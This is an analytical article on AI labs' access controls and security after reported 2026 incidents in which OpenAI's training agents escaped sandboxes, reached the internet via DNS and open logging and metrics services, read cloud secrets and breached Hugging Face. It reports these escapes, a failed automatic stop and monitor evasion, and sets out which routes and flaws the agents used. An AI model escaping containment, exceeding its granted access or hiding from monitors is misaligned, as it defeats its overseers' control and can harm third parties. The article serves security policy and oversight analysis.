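*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent got past OpenAI's outbound controls in September, despite upgrades the company made after July. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand.

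Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. When OpenAI had its agents attack its own defences, it gave them copies of its infrastructure, source code and configuration details. A company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) says the agents found no internet route that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. The statement does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators had not verified all of the fixes.

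Some of the weaknesses were in connections that the lab could not simply close. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some connections open for metrics, logging and authentication. Its agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. A credential broker needs similar connections, so engineers should test whether agents could escape the sandbox through it, as well as whether an intruder could steal credentials from it.

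The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Diario TI reports that the flaw affects Envoy, a popular proxy. If a lab uses Envoy both to add credentials and to filter outbound traffic, one flaw could compromise both layers. The lab could run different software for each, which would mean learning and patching two products, or it could make sure that a separate firewall still blocks outbound traffic when both proxies fail.

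## What AI labs have disclosed about their own access controls

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in August 2026 that they had cut standing permissions. Neither company said how many accounts had lost access or how many still had it, so outsiders can't tell how large the reductions were. The companies gave more detail about which controls exist and how much other work they stopped to build them.

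### OpenAI's rules for employees and workloads

In June 2024, OpenAI described its access controls, including AccessManager, a service that routes employees' access requests to approvers. Each resource has its own policy, which can be strict or loose. Access to sensitive resources expires unless the employee renews it.

OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager to steer employees away from generic roles with too many permissions. When an employee searches for a resource, the model suggests roles that would grant access to it. People check the choice when the employee requests the role and, if the policy requires it, again at multi-party approval. But the model can only suggest existing roles, so an employee who needs one checkpoint would still get access to 500 if the narrowest role covers that many.

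For workloads, OpenAI said in the same article that it used Kubernetes roles to enforce least privilege, and that only authorised workloads and users could retrieve secrets. Two years later, its agents used a compromised worker's cloud credentials to read 956 secrets. OpenAI's description may have been accurate at the time, because a worker whose role covers 956 secrets is authorised to read all of them. Outsiders learn very little from a lab's statement that it uses role-based access control unless the lab also discloses how much access the roles allow.

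OpenAI keeps the intended configuration of its infrastructure as code, and automated checks enforce it, usually several times a day. These checks should remove a permission that an engineer adds by hand and forgets, but not an excessive permission that is part of the approved configuration.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, monitoring, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. Multi-factor authentication protects employees' logins, not the service accounts that jobs use. Depending on how OpenAI sets up the other controls, they could apply to both kinds of account.

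### How OpenAI paused and resumed its research workloads

After the July breaches, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

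Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, a model with stronger hacking abilities. The cost of the pause is therefore a poor guide to what removing standing permissions would cost another lab.

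OpenAI said briefly in its August post that it had reconfigured its environment to "reduce standing privileges", among other changes, but did not say whether those privileges belonged to people or software. It was much more specific about monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people would be unable to continue with their workloads until their work met the new rules, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A rule like this gives researchers a strong reason to help with a migration. It also gives them a reason to argue that their own workloads are low-risk, so the lab needs someone else to classify them.

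OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold. Twenty-three days later, an agent in a training run reached the internet through DNS, and OpenAI paused work again. The agent exploited a network setting, so its escape is little evidence of whether OpenAI had reduced its standing permissions. But it does show that OpenAI restarted large-scale training before closing every connection to the internet.

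OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has restructured its research systems so that sandboxes also restrict a model's privileges. These limits apply to code inside a sandbox, so a launcher or storage service outside it could still have broad standing permissions.

OpenAI appears to regard access control as long-term engineering work. In an undated job advert, *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform*, the company asks for experience with workload identity and privileged access, though an advert is weak evidence of what it has already built.

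### Monitoring and safety cases

OpenAI also expects monitoring to catch what its access controls miss. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which the company ran the agents' recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

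A replay cannot show what the responders would have done with the alert. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue after an earlier alert. In September, a person began reviewing the DNS alert within three minutes, but stopping the run took hours. An intruder with broad permissions can do a lot in that time, so permissions still need to be narrowed even when detection is fast.

In its late-September guidelines, OpenAI described safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptably low. It called them an "aspirational north star", a goal it does not yet claim to meet. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports two recommendations that bear on access: attacking every service a model could touch during training to find its weaknesses, and keeping agent transcripts in storage that doesn't allow changes. The guidelines cover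 reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

A safety case could include a claim about permissions that is specific enough to check, such as that no account available to a training run can read another run's checkpoints. The evidence would be a map of what those accounts can reach and the results of attempts to use them to read other runs' checkpoints. An engineer could make the claim false by adding a role, so the lab would have to repeat the check whenever permissions changed.

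### Anthropic's company-wide effort

Anthropic began its main security effort in early April 2026, three months before the breaches. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company had more agents of its own than its existing access controls and monitoring could handle.

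The security work took priority over other projects, including research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers each spent two to three months on this, the total was 25 to 38 engineer-years. Anthropic has not published the exit criteria, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

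Anthropic reports that, as one result, fewer "human and automated accounts" have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This is clearer than OpenAI's statement because it explicitly includes software and specifies what the accounts could access. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts before or after, so the reduction could be small or large.

Anthropic also set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This is sensible, but OpenAI had a similar policy when its agents got out through the package server, so how well this works depends largely on which exceptions remain.

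Another change makes internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate. An intruder who reaches a service over the network can no longer use it anonymously, the way agents did when they rebuilt their message board at OpenAI. The change does not stop an intruder who has taken over a genuine workload.

Anthropic runs automated reviews of infrastructure code before engineers merge it, to avoid introducing new weaknesses. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

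Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The July break-ins by its models happened in that kind of environment, and Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to them. The incidents therefore don't show whether reducing standing access works.

The table separates changes each company reported as finished from those it was still making or had promised. "Finished" means only that the company reported a result. Outsiders may not have confirmed it, and the change may not have covered every system.

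| Date | Company | Reported as finished | Under way | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Expiring grants for employees' access to sensitive resources | Study of security standards for research systems | More research on security controls |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reduction in standing privileges and shared services | Migration of paused workloads, better security logs | A revised Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks |
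| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer accounts with standing access, default block on outbound traffic | Repair of sandbox misconfigurations, controls on employees' use of agents | More detail in its next Risk Report |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Initial guidelines for training | A framework for safety documentation | Further changes as the company learns |
| 18 November 2026 | OpenAI | Restructured research systems, clusters without internet access | Continuous attacks on its own defences | None specific to permissions |

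### Anthropic's definition of an insider

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the safeguards that the company's models require. Under the May 2025 version, the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop theft by "sophisticated insiders", a group that included people with persistent access to systems that process weights and people who could request time-limited access to them.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement about a week before announcing protections under that standard. He objected partly to the timing, since a commitment does little if a company can relax it just before it has to comply.

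The definition also affects how much credit a lab should get for removing standing permissions. Suppose 100 employees have standing access to weights and another 400 can request it. The definition excludes all 500 from the people the standard has to stop. If the lab requires the first 100 to request access too, no one has standing access, but the definition still excludes all 500.

One argument for the exclusion is that an employee who can get legitimate access for half an hour may be able to copy weights in that time. Counting such people as insiders is more realistic than treating them as outsiders whenever their access is off. But labs add approval and time limits largely to stop a single dishonest employee, and a standard that excludes everyone who can request access doesn't require the lab to show that these controls work.

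Settling the disagreement depends on how often the approval process would refuse an improper request. The 400 employees are almost equivalent to people with standing access if a program grants every request, but a lone employee is much closer to an outsider if two people who understand the job must agree. The same test applies to service accounts, although a policy written about people may not specify whether a compromised agent that can request access counts as an insider.

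### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels that labs can be measured against, based on the attackers a lab should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professional hackers looking for easy opportunities. Level 3 adds criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 covers ordinary operations by leading state-backed hacking organisations, and level 5 covers the most capable of these organisations when the target is a top priority.

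The levels on this scale depend on which attackers a lab can stop, so a list of the lab's controls is not enough to determine its level. A lab also cannot reach level 3 by restricting only employees' accounts, because an insider may be able to use a service account instead.

The July breaches give some reason to doubt that OpenAI's research environment could have stopped a level 4 attacker at the time. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws and became cluster administrators. They were looking for help with their tasks, not trying to take model weights, so the breaches did not directly test the environment's defenses against weight theft. OpenAI has since changed much of that environment.

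In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend level 3 security for models that could greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. Meta's framework from the same month restricted access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. In its August 2025 framework, xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing. These commitments describe goals or broad limits but don't give the number of service accounts that can read model weights.

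*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that RAND's levels don't measure whether a sandbox can hold an AI agent. It recommends a scoring system from March 2026 that divides a sandbox's defences into seven layers, one of which covers whether an agent can see, use or steal credentials. Strength scores run from 0 for no enforcement to 4 for limits built into the structure of the system. A limit scores 1 if the sandboxed program can ignore it, and 2 if the program can't bypass it but an operator could change it.

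A credential broker's rules would probably score 2, since an administrator can edit them. That score is a useful warning about agents that gain administrator rights, but it would be the same whether the rules allowed access to one checkpoint or 500. A lab would have to report both how strong each limit is and how much access it permits.

### Numbers that would allow a check

An outsider could learn a lot from the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, the median credential lifetime, and the share of access requests approved automatically, though each figure can mislead if reported alone.

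| Number | How it could mislead | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with standing access to weights | It can fall to zero while every account still gets access on request | Accounts that can reach weights by request or by taking over another account |
| Median credential lifetime | A few permanent keys do not change the median | The longest lifetime and the number of credentials that never expire |
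| Share of requests approved automatically | Routine jobs outnumber requests for weights | The same share for weights alone, and the share of requests refused |

In the hypothetical lab with 18,000 short jobs a day, a broker that gives each job a one-hour token issues 540,000 tokens in 30 days. If the lab also has 100 permanent keys, they make up about 0.02% of all credentials and the median lifetime is still one hour, even though one of those keys could open several clusters.

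The share of requests approved automatically can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose people at the same lab approve 40 bulk copies of weights a day and a program approves the 18,000 routine jobs. The program then approves 99.8% of all requests, which looks careless even though people approve every bulk copy. Automating those 40 approvals would remove the most important check but raise the share only to 100%.

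None of these numbers appears in OpenAI's 2024 article or in either company's August 2026 post, but both companies have published other operational figures. OpenAI estimated the cost of monitoring, and Anthropic reported that a spring review flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems.

Labs have a reason to keep some details private. OpenAI withheld information about its detection systems in 2024, and a list of accounts that can read weights would help a thief. The number of such accounts would be much less useful to an intruder. A lab that considers even that number too sensitive could show it to an auditor and publish the percentage change, provided it also says whether the number includes accounts that can get access on request.

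### What auditors and laws can demand

OpenAI says in its governance framework that its security programme is aligned with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. In these evaluations, an outside auditor tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time. If a stated control requires two people to approve each employee's access to weights, the auditor can inspect a sample of approvals. That test would not necessarily reveal that 150 build jobs could reach the same weights without any approval.

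If 5% of 2,000 service accounts have standing access that they shouldn't, an auditor's random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the problem is a single powerful account, the chance is only 3%. The auditor should therefore examine every account that can reach weights, secrets or the cluster's control plane, and randomly sample the rest.

OpenAI began a separate programme of outside assessments in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors, who focus on safeguards, monitoring and alignment (whether models behave as intended). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and technical documents when needed for an evaluation. OpenAI says the work also supports its promise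 of independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, but the assessors work on short engagements with an agreed scope, cannot read the company's Slack messages, and can speak only to certain people. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, but its first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in one large training run.

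If an assessor did look at permissions, publication rules would affect what it could disclose. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that 300 accounts could still read weights, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo couldn't publish the number without establishing it independently. It could still report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

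Permissions are easier to verify independently than many claims about a model's behaviour. An assessor with read access to the lab's roles, bindings and infrastructure code could calculate what each account can reach and compare the result with the live cluster, without relying on what employees remember. OpenAI could add this work to a later phase without giving anyone access to the weights.

Under the new laws, labs have so far published more descriptions of their controls than measurements. OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as a public summary of its safety and security framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The governance framework describes approval, logging and encryption in general terms, which OpenAI evidently considers suitable for both purposes. Regulators would need to ask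 for counts and definitions to make labs' descriptions comparable.

A lawsuit could force OpenAI to disclose more about its access controls. ITPro reports that California has sued the company, and that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case reaches discovery, the state could seek access logs and lists of permissions that OpenAI has never published.

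In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. It left open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would play. For the first limit, OpenAI suggested criteria that focus on whether people can monitor a model. A lab could meet such criteria while hundreds of its service accounts still had standing access to weights, unless regulators also required it to count and limit those accounts.
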